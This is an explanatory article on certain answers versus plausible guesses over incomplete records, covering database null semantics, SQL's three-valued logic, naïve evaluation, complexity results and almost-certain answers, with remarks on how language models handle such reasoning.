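# Certain answers and plausible guesses when language models reason over incomplete records

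## Guaranteed answers, possible answers and missing facts

An incomplete record is a table, document or set of facts with missing values or entries. Most records people use are incomplete. For example, a hospital file may lack a test result, or a staff directory may omit people who joined last week. Some conclusions from such a record are true whatever the missing facts turn out to be. Database researchers call these certain answers, and have worked since the late 1970s on how to define and compute them. Other conclusions are only likely, because some ways of filling the gaps would make them false. Offering one of these as the answer is a plausible guess.

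People now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions about incomplete records. Database theory precisely defines the difference between certain answers and plausible guesses, so experiments can test whether the models keep the two apart. A very small table is enough to show the difference.

### One table with one gap

Suppose a clinic has three patients, Ana, Ben and Cal, and keeps this table of diagnoses:

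| Patient | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Ana | G10 |
| Ben | (unknown) |
| Cal | J45 |

The codes come from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, where G10 stands for Huntington's disease and J45 for asthma. Ben has a diagnosis, but nobody entered the code, so his blank is a null, a placeholder for a value that exists but is unknown. A field can also be blank because no value exists. *Incomplete Information*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Databases* by Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu (1995), contrasts the unrecorded make of a car that John bought with the blank spouse field of an unmarried woman.

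We can complete the table by putting a code such as G10 or J45 in Ben's row. Each completed table is a possible world of the record, and there is one for each code Ben might have.

The answer to "Who has no G10 diagnosis?" is Cal in the world where Ben has G10, and Ben and Cal in all the others. Cal is a certain answer because Cal appears in every world's answer. Ben appears in at least one but not all, so he is a possible answer but not a certain one. Huntington's disease is rare, so a doctor who replies "Ben and Cal" will probably be right, but including Ben is a plausible guess.

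### Missing rows

So far the table had a missing value but no missing rows. Suppose some diagnoses reach the clinic late, so the table may lack whole rows. In one possible world, Cal has both asthma and Huntington's disease, but nobody has entered the second row yet. Cal is therefore no longer a certain answer, and neither is anyone else.

Reading a record on the assumption that whatever it does not list is false is the closed-world assumption. On the open-world assumption, whatever it does not list is unknown. The choice matters a great deal for some questions and not at all for others (the list of patients is complete throughout):

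| Question | Certain, closed world | Possible, closed world | Certain, open world | Possible, open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has no G10 diagnosis? | Cal | Ben, Cal | nobody | Ben, Cal |
| Who has a G10 diagnosis? | Ana | Ana, Ben | Ana | Ana, Ben, Cal |
| Who has some diagnosis? | all three | all three | all three | all three |

In the last row, Ben's code is unknown, but he certainly has a diagnosis, because any code that could fill the gap is a diagnosis. A system can therefore go wrong by abstaining too freely as well as by guessing too freely. If it says that a question cannot be answered whenever it meets a null, it will miss answers that the record guarantees.

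The names of the two assumptions go back to Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*. His everyday example is an airline database. If it has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, a traveller concludes that the flight does not go there. His smaller example is similar to the clinic's. A table with four rows records which of four teachers teach which of three students, and the question is who does not teach student B. The common-sense answer is the two teachers who have no row with B. This cannot be deduced from the rows alone, because a missing row proves nothing. To deduce it, someone would have to write out the eight pairs of teacher and student that do not hold, and in a database of realistic size the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption supplies the negative facts without anyone having to list them, but Reiter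 stressed that it requires total knowledge of the domain.

Reiter also found that the assumption can lead to a contradiction. His version treats as false every basic fact that cannot be proved from the database. Suppose a database holds only the information that a or b has some property. Neither "a has it" nor "b has it" can be proved, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the database. Ben's null is the same kind of either-or fact, because he has one of the codes but no one can prove which. *Certain Answers as Objects and Knowledge* (Libkin, 2016) avoids the contradiction by first filling the nulls in every allowed way and then closing the table to further rows. Its open-world definition also fills the nulls first, but then permits further rows.

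In a retrospective review of Reiter's paper, Tomasz Imielinski (1999) called the assumptions "two equally reasonable ways of interpreting the database content". That is fair for databases in general, but for a given record usually only one of them is reasonable. Which one depends on record completeness, meaning whether whoever kept the record listed everything within the scope that the question asks about. The designer of an airline database can settle this once for all its users, but a person or language model reading a discharge letter has to work it out from the wording.

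### The definition and its gaps

Write D for the record, ⟦D⟧ for the set of its possible worlds, and Q(W) for the answers to question Q in a complete world W. The certain answers are the ones common to all the worlds:

certain(Q, D) = ⋂ { Q(W) : W ∈ ⟦D⟧ }

Taking the union instead of the intersection gives the possible answers. For the clinic's first question in the closed world, the intersection of {Cal} and {Ben, Cal} is {Cal}, and their union is {Ben, Cal}.

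Adding worlds can therefore only remove certain answers. Extra knowledge rules out worlds, so it can add certain answers. If the clinic knows that Ben's diagnosis is some lung disease, the world with G10 in his row is ruled out, and Ben becomes a certain answer too, although his code is still blank. Certainty thus depends on both the record and the assumptions about how its gaps may be filled. The definition doesn't provide a practical method for finding certain answers, since there may be infinitely many worlds, and computing the answers without checking each world is a hard problem.

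Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model behind most of today's databases, handled nulls with a third truth value beside true and false. Libkin credits John Grant with the first mention of certain answers, in 1977, and Witold Lipski with the formal definition two years later. The fullest early treatment is Imielinski and Lipski's *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (1984). One of its sample tables is a timetable in which an unknown teacher, x, gives the databases course on Monday and Thursday. This x is a marked null, which has a label so that the same unknown can appear in several places. The label makes it certain that one person teaches on both days, which would be merely possible if the table had two plain blanks instead.

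Imielinski and Lipski also said that a method for answering questions over such tables should be safe and complete. A safe method never produces an incorrect conclusion, and a complete one produces every valid conclusion that the query language can express. Safety is close to what is now usually called soundness, the property of never returning an answer that is not certain. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a system that never returns anything is sound.

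The intersection has critics, most prominently Libkin. When a query asks for the clinic's whole table, the intersection keeps the rows for Ana and Cal, which are the same in every world, and drops Ben's row, which is different in each. Anyone who reads the result as a complete table will conclude that Ben has no diagnosis, which is false in every possible world. Libkin concludes that certain answers should sometimes contain nulls or be statements such as "Ben has some diagnosis", instead of a bare list of rows. Reiter's paper already allowed similar statements. In one example, everyone is in one of two cities, the database does not place one person in either, and the answer for that person is "in B or in V".

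The same loss can occur when somebody answers a question in steps, as *Incomplete Information* points out with a different example. If we read the names off the two surviving rows, the patients with a diagnosis are Ana and Cal. If we ask directly for the patients with a diagnosis, all three are certain answers. Any system that works through intermediate results can therefore lose certain answers if it keeps only what is certain at each step.

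The same definition applies when the problem is something other than blanks. Kolaitis (2026), in *Possible Worlds and Certain Answers*, presents it as a common framework for incomplete, inconsistent and uncertain data. Suppose the clinic allows one diagnosis per patient, but a merger of two files has left Cal with both J45 and J44, another lung disease. Deleting either row gives a possible world. Cal has no G10 diagnosis in either world, so that answer remains certain despite the conflicting rows.

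### Certain, probable and true

Calling an answer probable requires weights on the possible worlds, which the table does not contain. If one patient in a thousand at the clinic has Huntington's disease (G10), and Ben is like the rest, the chance that he has no G10 diagnosis is 99.9%. He is still not a certain answer, and would not be one even if the rate were one in a million, as long as the world with G10 in his row remains possible.

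The weights are also easy to get wrong. *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* (2026) attaches probabilities to possible worlds by way of a statistical model of why values go missing. The reason can matter more than the base rate. If the clinic's clerks leave a code blank mainly when a patient asks for privacy, and patients with Huntington's disease ask more often than others, then the blank is itself evidence for G10, and 99.9% is too high. The certain answer, Cal, stays put through all of this, since it does not depend on the weights. Even among likely worlds *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* separates those that best fit the assumed mechanism from those that are simply most probable, so "plausible" has no single meaning here. (How well stated probabilities match the facts is yet another matter, known as calibration.)

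A certain answer can still be false. If a clerk typed J45 for Cal where the doctor wrote G10, Cal is a certain answer to the clinic's first question even though he does not belong there. Lipski (1979), in *On Data Bases with Incomplete Information*, built this distinction between truth and certainty into the logic of queries. Under his external interpretation, a query is about reality and ordinary logic applies, so either Ben has G10 or he does not. Under the internal interpretation, a query is about the database's information about reality, and neither statement about Ben need hold, because the clinic can establish neither. The resulting logic is related to S4, a standard logic of necessity.

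A certain answer depends only on the record and the assumptions about its gaps. It is guaranteed to add no new errors, but it can still be false if the record or the assumptions are wrong. A system that reads only the record cannot guarantee more than this.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a decoding procedure may then adjust these probabilities, for instance by keeping only some of the best candidates, before drawing one token from the adjusted distribution. That token is added to the text and the process repeats. Suppose a model is given the clinic's table and the question about G10, and has written "Cal". It may now stop or go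 on with "and Ben", depending on probabilities over tokens, not over the codes that Ben might have. A high probability for "Cal" may reflect Cal's row in the table or the way such sentences usually go, and the number doesn't show which. The procedure doesn't mark whether an answer follows from the record or is merely likely, even if the model writes "certainly", because it draws that word in the same way as any other.

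*Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, gives an example of an invalid inference by these models, which are trained only to continue text. Given that Sam made dinner if Ann had lunch, and that Sam made dinner, a base model produces the invalid conclusion that Ann had lunch. According to the paper, exactly the same internal circuits produce the model's valid conclusions from other premises, so even those are by-products of generating plausible text.

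This argument is about models trained only for linguistic plausibility. The models people use have been trained further, with much of that training rewarding correct answers, and many write out long reasoning before they reply. Such a model could learn to check each of Ben's possible codes, even though the sampling procedure has no step for doing so. We can conclude from the mechanism that the guarantee is not built in, but not how often the answers go wrong.

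### The question and the evidence for it

The open questions are whether language models reasoning over incomplete records distinguish what is true in every possible world from what is only likely, and whether anything added to a model can guarantee that it does. Proofs can establish which answers a record guarantees and how much computation it takes to find them. These results hold for every record of the kind they describe, but they apply to a particular model only if it meets their assumptions.

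Controlled experiments can test the models' behaviour directly because the experimenter builds the record and knows what follows from it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses 1,280 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, in all four combinations of valid or invalid with plausible or implausible, to reveal whether a model judges by plausibility. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests when a missing entry justifies a negative answer, and describes the scope of the record in ordinary language instead of using a formal label.

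Such experiments are hard to score because a model that answers "Cal" to the clinic's first question is right in a closed world but wrong in an open one, and it may have assumed either. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in computer code. It treats a program fragment as a space of possible completions and judges a model's inference relative to the completions allowed, but notes that the model's assumptions usually can't be observed directly. An experiment that doesn't specify how to read the record may therefore count a different assumption as a reasoning mistake.

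Case reports show that people outside the laboratory have mistaken plausible guesses for facts. Lawyers, for example, have filed citations to court decisions that a chatbot had made up. These reports do not show how often such mistakes happen. Evaluations of whole systems measure error rates for the tools people use, but a wrong answer can come from a bad search, a misread table or a guess, and the overall score does not separate these.

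## Proofs about computing guaranteed answers from databases with gaps

SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, does not compute certain answers. Even on the clinic's table of three patients, it can return a patient who is not a certain answer or leave out one who is. This is partly because of a flaw in SQL's design, which programmers can work around, and partly because computing certain answers is difficult for any system.

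### What SQL returns for Ben

SQL has a third truth value, unknown, besides true and false. Any comparison with a null is unknown, even if the other side is also a null. AND, OR and NOT follow the three-valued logic of the mathematician Stephen Kleene. "Unknown AND false" is false and "unknown OR true" is true, because the known part settles the result. Every other combination with an unknown part is unknown, and so is "NOT unknown". A query keeps only the rows for which its condition is true.

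Suppose the clinic keeps its patients' names in a table called Patients and their codes in one called Diagnoses. A programmer could ask who has no G10 diagnosis like this:

```sql
SELECT name FROM Patients
WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT * FROM Diagnoses
   WHERE Diagnoses.patient = Patients.name
   AND Diagnoses.code = 'G10')
```

When SQL checks Ben, the inner query compares his null with G10. The result is unknown, so the inner query drops his row and returns nothing. NOT EXISTS checks only whether the inner query returned any rows, so it is true for Ben, and SQL lists him along with Cal. The output doesn't show that Cal is a guaranteed answer and Ben is not.

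Now suppose the programmer asks for the patients whose code is G10 or is not G10:

```sql
SELECT patient FROM Diagnoses
WHERE code = 'G10' OR code <> 'G10'
```

Every possible code meets this condition, so all three patients are certain answers. But SQL evaluates both comparisons as unknown for Ben, and "unknown OR unknown" is unknown, so it returns only Ana and Cal. A different truth table would not fix this, because it must give the same result whenever OR joins two unknowns. That result would have to apply both to "Ben's code is G10 or is not G10", which must be true, and to "Ben's code is G10 or J45", which may be false.

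Guagliardo and Libkin (2017), in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, call the wrongly included answers false positives and the missing ones false negatives. They treat false positives as worse because they are falsehoods, while false negatives only hide some of the truth. Which kind SQL produces can depend on small differences in how the query is worded. Suppose someone asks which codes on the clinic's full list no patient has. No code is a certain answer, since Ben might have any of them. A query with NOT IN correctly returns nothing, because a single null in the inner list keeps NOT IN from ever being true. The same query written with NOT EXISTS returns every code except G10 and J45.

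Ben is at least a good guess, but SQL can also return answers that are almost always wrong. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) shows this with three one-column tables. R and S each contain only the value 1, T contains only a null, and the query asks for values in R that are not in "S minus T". If the null stands for anything other than 1, then "S minus T" contains 1 and the answer is empty. SQL returns 1, which is right only if the null stands for 1.

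Console and colleagues trace such results to the end of each WHERE clause, where SQL discards the unknown rows together with the false ones and keeps no record of the difference. A NOT further out then turns the lost "unknown" into "true". Critics of SQL have often blamed the third truth value itself, but the analysis is fairly favourable to Kleene's three-valued logic. Starting from six truth values for what one may know about a statement across possible worlds, Console and colleagues prove that Kleene's three are the largest part of that system compatible with the rearrangements that database software uses to speed up queries. They also prove that ordinary two-valued logic can express everything that the core of SQL does with three, so SQL's designers could have done without the third value.

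A language model that translates questions into SQL will pass on all these errors, even if every translation is faithful.

### Treating nulls as new values

For a large class of questions, naïve evaluation finds the certain answers without considering the possible worlds. It runs the query on the incomplete table, treating each marked null as a value equal only to itself, and then removes any row of the result that still contains a null.

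Suppose the clinic knows that Dr Diaz treats whatever Ben has, although nobody knows what that is. With x as the marked null, the two tables are:

| Patient | Code |
|---|---|
| Ana | G10 |
| Ben | x |
| Cal | J45 |

| Code | Doctor |
|---|---|
| G10 | Dr Evans |
| x | Dr Diaz |

A query to find out which doctors treat which patients joins the tables wherever the codes are equal and keeps the names. Naïve evaluation matches G10 with G10 and x with x, which pairs Ana with Dr Evans and Ben with Dr Diaz. Neither row contains a null, so it keeps both, and both are certain answers. SQL would miss Ben because it has no marked nulls, and comparing one null with another gives unknown.

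Imielinski and Lipski proved in 1984 that naïve evaluation gives exactly the certain answers for positive queries. These queries select rows by equality, join tables, merge results by union and keep chosen columns (projection), all without negation.

The first half of the proof shows that naïve evaluation finds every certain answer. One possible world fills each null with its own new value, found nowhere else in the record or the query. Running the query in that world is the same calculation as naïve evaluation. A certain answer appears in every world, including this one, so naïve evaluation returns it. This half doesn't require the query to be positive, but it does require an unlimited supply of values. If G10 and J45 were the only codes, Ben would certainly have one of the two, and naïve evaluation would miss this.

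The other half of the proof shows that every answer returned is certain. An answer to a positive query depends on particular rows and on equalities between values in them. Filling in the nulls keeps those rows, and values that were equal stay equal. If the record allows extra rows, adding them doesn't invalidate the answer. The answer therefore holds in every possible world.

The second half fails for queries with negation. Treating x as a new value makes "x is not G10" true, but that becomes false if x turns out to be G10. Equal values stay equal when somebody fills the gaps, but different values can become equal. For "Who has no G10 diagnosis?", naïve evaluation returns Ben and Cal, as SQL does.

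Gheerbrant, Libkin and Sirangelo generalized this observation in *When is Naïve Evaluation Possible?* (2013). Under mild conditions, naïve evaluation works for a yes-or-no query exactly when learning more about the record can never turn a yes into a no. What counts as learning more depends on whether the world is closed or open. Suppose the question is "Which doctors have seen every patient on the list?" In a closed world, a doctor matched with every row of the list stays matched when the nulls are filled, so naïve evaluation is still exact. In an open world, the list might lack a patient whom the doctor has never met, so the match isn't guaranteed. Naïve evaluation works in an open world for a yes-or-no query in first-order logic (roughly the core of SQL, with "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every") only if the query is equivalent to a positive one.

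Treating nulls as ordinary values is provably correct for many everyday questions. It can fail when a question involves "not", "no", "none", "except" or "different from".

### Answers with conditions attached

Conditional tables, also from Imielinski and Lipski's 1984 paper, can handle negation. Each row has a condition on the nulls that specifies when the row is present. Each step of a query combines the conditions of the rows it uses, without having to decide immediately whether an unknown comparison is true.

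For "Who has no G10 diagnosis?" the calculation first selects the rows of the diagnosis table where the code is G10. Ana's row gets the condition G10 = G10, Ben's gets x = G10, and Cal's gets J45 = G10. The query then subtracts these patients from the list of all patients, which negates each condition:

| Patient | Condition for having no G10 diagnosis | Worlds where it holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
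| Ana | G10 ≠ G10 | none | not an answer |
| Ben | x ≠ G10 | all except those where x is G10 | possible answer |
| Cal | J45 ≠ G10 | all | certain answer |

A candidate is a certain answer exactly when its condition is true for every way of filling the nulls that the record's assumptions allow, and a possible answer when its condition is true for at least one. For example, if the clinic knows that Ben has a lung disease, the condition attached to Ben is true for every allowed filling.

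The method also corrects SQL's other error. For "code is G10 or is not G10", Ben's condition is "x = G10 or x ≠ G10", which is true for any value of x. Kleene's logic evaluates this condition to "unknown" because it replaces each comparison with "unknown" and doesn't record that both involve the same x.

Keeping the conditions means having to check whether each one is always true. This is easy with one null, but a query over thousands of rows with hundreds of nulls can produce conditions with very many parts. Checking these conditions makes the whole problem hard.

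### Why the general problem is hard

The proof of hardness uses graph colouring. A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join some pairs of them. A three-colouring gives every node one of three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph has a three-colouring is NP-complete. This means that a proposed colouring is easy to check, but a fast method that could always decide whether one exists would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

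Any graph can become an incomplete record. One table lists its edges and has no gaps. Another lists each node with its colour, and every colour is a different null. Now ask this yes-or-no question:

*Does some edge join two nodes of the same colour, or does some node have a colour other than red, green and blue?*

Each possible world of the record gives every node a colour. If the graph has a three-colouring, the answer is no in the world that uses it, because neither part of the question is true there. So yes is not a certain answer. If the graph has no three-colouring, the answer is yes in every world, because each world either uses a colour other than red, green and blue or gives two neighbours the same colour. So yes is a certain answer exactly when the graph cannot be three-coloured.

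The first case occurs with three nodes that are all joined to one another, because colouring them red, green and blue makes the answer no. With four nodes all joined to one another, three colours are not enough, so the answer is yes in every world. Anyone can check graphs this small by hand. With 100 nodes, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to assign the three colours. Clever methods avoid trying most of them, but no known method is fast on every graph.

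A program that could quickly decide whether "yes" is certain, for this one fixed question and any record, could therefore quickly decide three-colourability. Without the negated part, "a colour other than red, green and blue", the query is positive and the problem becomes trivial, because some world gives every node its own colour. Libkin's 2018 lecture slides, titled *Incomplete Information* like the textbook chapter, use a variant in which the nodes are nulls and the query asks whether there are four different nodes or an edge from a node to itself.

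In a closed world, deciding whether an answer to a fixed first-order query is certain is always in coNP, the class of problems where a "no" has a short, easily checked proof. To show that an answer is not certain, it is enough to produce one world where it fails. That world needs only the values in the record and the query, plus one new value for each null, since the query cannot tell other values apart. Anyone can then run the query in that world and see that the answer is missing. For some queries, such as the colouring question, the problem is as hard as any in coNP.

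Computing certain answers can be impossible in an open world. As *Incomplete Information* explains, every database is then a possible world for an empty record. Deciding whether "yes" is a certain answer therefore means deciding whether a logical sentence is true in every finite database, and no program can do that for all sentences.

These proofs apply to any system that answers questions, whether it is a database engine or a neural network. SQL's core does so little computation that it provably cannot return exactly the certain answers, even if P equals NP, meaning that every NP problem has a fast solution. A language model does more computation, but the amount per token grows at most polynomially with the length of the text, so the total is polynomial if its reasoning is also of polynomial length. Unless P equals NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved, such a model cannot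 answer the colouring question correctly for every record. On some records it must give a wrong answer, abstain, or take far longer. Random sampling does not remove this limit, under the similar and equally common assumption that some NP problems have no fast randomised solution.

The hardness result applies only to the worst records as their size grows without limit. A real model reads records of limited size, so it could still succeed on every record that anyone gives it. If a model lists Ben as certain to have no G10 diagnosis, computational complexity is not the cause, because his case takes one step to check.

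In practice, the proof also means that users will find it easier to verify a model's claim that an answer is not guaranteed than a claim that it is, at least for questions with negation. A system can always support the first claim with a single filled-in record where the answer fails, which the user can check. In general, no such short evidence exists for the second claim unless NP and coNP are the same.

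### Queries that return only certain answers

If nobody can compute all the certain answers quickly, a system can still aim to return nothing else. It would have soundness, at the cost of missing some certain answers. For the clinic's question a small change to the SQL is enough. The last line of the inner query becomes:

```sql
   AND (Diagnoses.code = 'G10'
        OR Diagnoses.code IS NULL)
```

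The inner query now finds everyone who might have a G10 diagnosis, including Ben, so NOT EXISTS is false for him and SQL returns only Cal.

In 2015, Libkin's *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers* proposed a way to make such changes automatically for any query. The method translates each query into two, one for the rows that are certainly in the answer and one for the rows that are certainly not. A row counts as certainly absent from a table only if no way of filling the nulls would make it equal to a row in the table. The method is sound, and in theory it is as efficient as SQL. In practice, the query for certain absences has to build every combination of values in the database and then rule some out. A table of 1,000 rows and three columns can hold 3,000 different values, which makes 27 billion possible three-value rows. Some test queries ran out of memory on databases with fewer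 than 1,000 rows.

Guagliardo and Libkin's 2016 study, *Making SQL Queries Correct on Incomplete Databases*, replaced the list of certain absences with a list of possible presences, which is far shorter. A row is certainly in "A minus B" if it is certainly in A and cannot match any row that might be in B. The extra line applies this rule to Ben. Their translation applies the rule throughout a query, including inside nested negations, and they proved that it never returns a false positive.

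They then tested it on TPC-H, a standard benchmark of data about customers, orders and suppliers. Few of the benchmark's own queries use NOT EXISTS, so they added some from textbooks, for a total of four. The benchmark's data has no nulls, so they deleted values at random, at rates from 0.5% to 10%. To measure false positives, they generated 100 small databases at each rate, ran each query five times on each database, and checked the results with a program written for that query. These programs detect only some of the false positives, so the true rates may be higher.

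Guagliardo and Libkin report that every query they tested returned false positives when only 0.5% of values were missing, and that in extreme cases almost all of the answers were false positives. This is strong evidence that the errors occur outside invented examples, but it does not show how common they are, because the researchers picked queries with negation and real values do not go missing at random. In *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*, Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues surveyed people who work with databases and found that many were dissatisfied with SQL's answers when queries use negation or aggregation (sums, counts and averages) on data with nulls.

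The cost of the sound translation varied a great deal:

| Queries | Time compared with ordinary SQL |
|---|---|
| Half of those tested | 1% to 4% slower |
| A query whose SQL answers were nearly all false positives | more than 1,000 times faster on average |
| A query that joins several large tables inside NOT EXISTS | about half the speed on 1 GB of data, a quarter on 10 GB |

The huge speed-up arose because the translated query could detect early that there were no certain answers and stop, while the original kept collecting wrong ones. The slowdown came mostly from the database software, which produces poor query plans for conditions of the form "equal or null".

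The translation misses some certain answers. Like SQL, it leaves Ben out of the results for "code is G10 or is not G10". It can even miss answers that SQL finds. Guagliardo and Libkin give a case where a row could belong to an intermediate result only if a null were 1. The translation records that the row might be there but, unlike a conditional table, drops the condition, so it rules out an answer that is in fact certain.

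On the benchmark, the translation returned all the certain answers that SQL had returned. This comparison does not count certain answers that both missed, so it does not show that the translation found them all. Console and colleagues describe a later test by other researchers, who compared the translation's output with the true certain answers. The translation never returned a false positive, but the share of certain answers it found fell quickly as more values went missing.

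A system can recover some of the losses by keeping conditions longer. Console and colleagues describe four methods by Greco, Molinaro and Trubitsyna that work on conditional tables. The most eager method reduces every condition to true, false or unknown after each step of the query, and it gives the same results as Guagliardo and Libkin's translation. The method that keeps conditions longest simplifies them and reduces them only at the end. All four are sound and run in polynomial time, but conditional tables seem to slow the database down. *Querying Data Exchange Settings Beyond Positive Queries* (2023) proves similar properties for a method applied to data moved between databases with different structures. The method never returns an uncertain answer, and for positive queries it returns all the certain ones. The paper adds that, as far as its authors know, no existing approximation has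 a guarantee of how complete its answers are.

That gap matters to anyone judging a system by its soundness alone. The number of certain answers a sound method finds has to be measured by experiment, and the tests so far cover few queries.

### Disagreement over the definition

Each proof above relies on a definition of a certain answer, and researchers disagree on the best one. In *How to Define Certain Answers*, Libkin says the usual definition, by intersection, can give results that are "counterintuitive or just plain wrong". He mainly objects that it drops rows such as Ben's when a query returns the whole table.

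The simplest repair, which goes back to Lipski in 1984, is to let certain answers contain nulls. A row with nulls is certain if, however we fill the nulls in the record, filling the row in the same way gives a row of the answer. The row "Ben, x" is certain because if x is J44, the answer contains "Ben, J44", and the same holds for every other code. The certain rows without nulls are exactly those in the intersection, so whether Cal is a certain answer doesn't depend on which definition we use. The soundness proofs for the translated queries also use this definition with nulls.

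Libkin proposed a more general definition, based on how informative a table is. One table is less informative than another if every possible world of the second is also a possible world of the first. Filling a null makes a table more informative, because it removes worlds. The certain answer is the most informative table that is no more informative than the answer in any world. It contains everything the answers have in common and nothing that would be wrong in one of them. If a query copies the clinic's table, the certain answer has all three rows, with a null for Ben's code.

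Under this approach, one also has to decide how to read the answer, and Libkin argues that the answer need not follow the same assumption as the record. Take the question "Is Ben's code G10?", with the usual convention that an empty answer stands for no. If the answer is read as a closed world, yes and no contradict each other and have nothing in common, so no certain answer exists. If it is read as an open world, the rows it lists are true and the rest is left undecided. An empty answer is then always safe, but it means only that yes is not guaranteed. To tell "no" from "cannot say", one also has to check whether "Ben's code is not G10" is certain.

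Console and colleagues collect what is known about whether these answers exist and how large they can be:

| Definition | Copy of the clinic's table | Does the answer always exist? | Size of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | rows for Ana and Cal | yes | at most polynomial in the record |
| Certain answers with nulls | all three rows, with x for Ben | yes | at most polynomial in the record |
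| Most informative answer | all three rows, with a null for Ben | in a closed world yes, in an open world not always | exponential for some queries |

(The table covers queries whose results do not depend on the particular names of values, which includes most of those that theorists study.)

For some queries over an open-world record, no most informative answer exists, because for every correct table there is a longer correct table that contains more information. In a closed world, a most informative table always exists, but even for some positive queries it is exponentially larger than the record. The proven upper limit on its size is doubly exponential, and nobody knows whether it can be more than exponentially larger.

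One way around this problem is to describe the certain answer as the set of all statements that hold for the answer in every possible world, instead of as a table. This set includes statements such as "Ben has some diagnosis" and "one or two patients have no G10 diagnosis". It always exists but may be infinite, so a system that answers this way has to choose which statements to give. Anyone who replies in ordinary language routinely makes the same choice, and there is no agreed standard for which certain statements a good reply must include.

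We have to choose a definition when queries compute counts or sums. The number of patients with no G10 diagnosis is one in the world where Ben has G10 and two in the others. The intersection of these answers is empty, and so is the set of certain answers with nulls. Toussaint, Guagliardo and Libkin (2020), in *Knowledge-Preserving Certain Answers for SQL-like Queries*, point out that more than 90% of the queries in the TPC-H benchmark create new values in ways like this, so the classical theory does not cover them.

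Toussaint and colleagues give the example of a table with one row, which holds an unknown number x and the number 1. The query returns both numbers and their sum, so the natural answer is x, 1 and x + 1. Certain answers with nulls give nothing, because x + 1 is not a value in the table. The most informative answer is a row with two new nulls, which has lost the connection with x. If x later turns out to be 5, nobody can work out from that row that the sum is 6. Toussaint and colleagues therefore require a certain answer to stay correct and keep its links to the record as people learn more about the missing values. They show how to define such answers for queries that do arithmetic, and offer a way to approximate them that database software could use.

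## Theorems and measurements on answers that are almost certain

"Ben has no G10 diagnosis" is not a certain answer, even if his blank code is very unlikely to be G10. Libkin's *Certain Answers Meet Zero–One Laws* (2018) proposed a finer measure, based on the share of possible worlds in which an answer holds.

### The 0–1 law

There can be infinitely many worlds, so nobody can count them directly. Libkin instead numbers the possible values, lets each null take any of the first k with equal probability, and calculates the share of fillings in which the answer holds as k grows. The answer about Ben fails for only one of the k codes, G10, so its share is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 with ten codes, 0.99 with a hundred, and tends to 1. The share for "Ben has J45" is 1/k, which tends to 0.

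An answer whose probability tends to 1 in this way is an almost certain answer. Libkin proved that the probability of every possible answer tends to either 0 or 1, and that it tends to 1 for exactly the answers that naïve evaluation returns. Logicians call results of this kind 0–1 laws. The classic one, from the 1970s, is about random graphs as they grow, whereas in Libkin's version the record stays the same and only the set of possible values grows.

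The law holds for generic queries, which don't depend on particular values except the ones they name. "Who has no G10 diagnosis?" names G10 and treats all other codes alike, so swapping J45 with J44 throughout the record doesn't change the answer. "Whose code comes after G10 in the alphabet?" is not generic. Libkin notes that questions about order or arithmetic need a different measure. His law also doesn't cover queries that create new values, such as sums.

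The law holds because, when there are very many possible values, the nulls almost always take values that differ from one another and from everything in the record and the query. A generic query gives the same result for all such fillings, apart from the names of the new values, and naïve evaluation computes that result.

So almost certain answers are no harder to compute than the query itself, even where certain answers are coNP-hard. In the three-colouring question, naïve evaluation treats each node's colour as new, and therefore not red, green or blue, so it answers "yes" for every graph. With 12,000 possible colours and four nodes, the chance that all four are red, green or blue is about one in 256 trillion. The problem becomes easy because the worlds where this happens, the only ones that made it hard, have negligible weight. "Yes" is therefore almost certain, but it gives no information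 about whether the graph has a three-colouring.

### Ben's odds and the values that stay likely

*Almost Certain Query Answering over Incomplete Relational and Graph Data* (Liu, Libkin and Ternovska, 2026) gives an example of recruiting a control group for a study of the disorder coded G10. Nobody in the group may have the disorder, but some candidates have a blank diagnosis code. The example uses the World Health Organization's classification, which has more than 12,000 codes. If 12,000 codes are equally likely, the chance that a blank is not G10 is 1 − 1/12,000, or about 0.99992.

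That is good enough for many purposes, but the risk grows with the number of people. If the study recruits 1,000 people with blank codes, and their codes are independent, the chance that none of them has G10 is only about 92%.

If one of Ben's parents had Huntington's disease, the chance that Ben's code is G10 would be near one half, because each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting it. The guess would then be too unreliable to use. Adding more codes to the classification would not help, because G10 would still have about half the probability. Libkin's paper already mentioned a patient's disease as a case where some values are more likely than others.

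Liu and colleagues generalised the law to unequal probabilities and let each null have its own distribution. Their version requires that the nulls be independent and that the probability of each null's most likely value tend to 0 as the number of possible values grows.

The proof uses the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. Suppose the record has m nulls, and the record and the query contain c known values between them. Let M be the highest probability that any null has of taking any single value. Naïve evaluation is right whenever all the nulls take new and different values, which can fail in two ways:

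- A null takes one of the known values. For a given null and a given value the chance is at most M, and there are m × c such combinations, so the total is at most mcM.
- Two nulls take the same value. For a given pair, this chance is the sum, over all values v, of p(v) × q(v), where p and q are the two nulls' probabilities. Since p(v) is never more than M and the q(v) add up to 1, the sum is at most M. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

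Adding these gives

P(naïve evaluation is wrong about an answer) ≤ (mc + m(m − 1)/2) × M

The record and the query are fixed, so m and c do not change. If M tends to 0, so does the whole bound.

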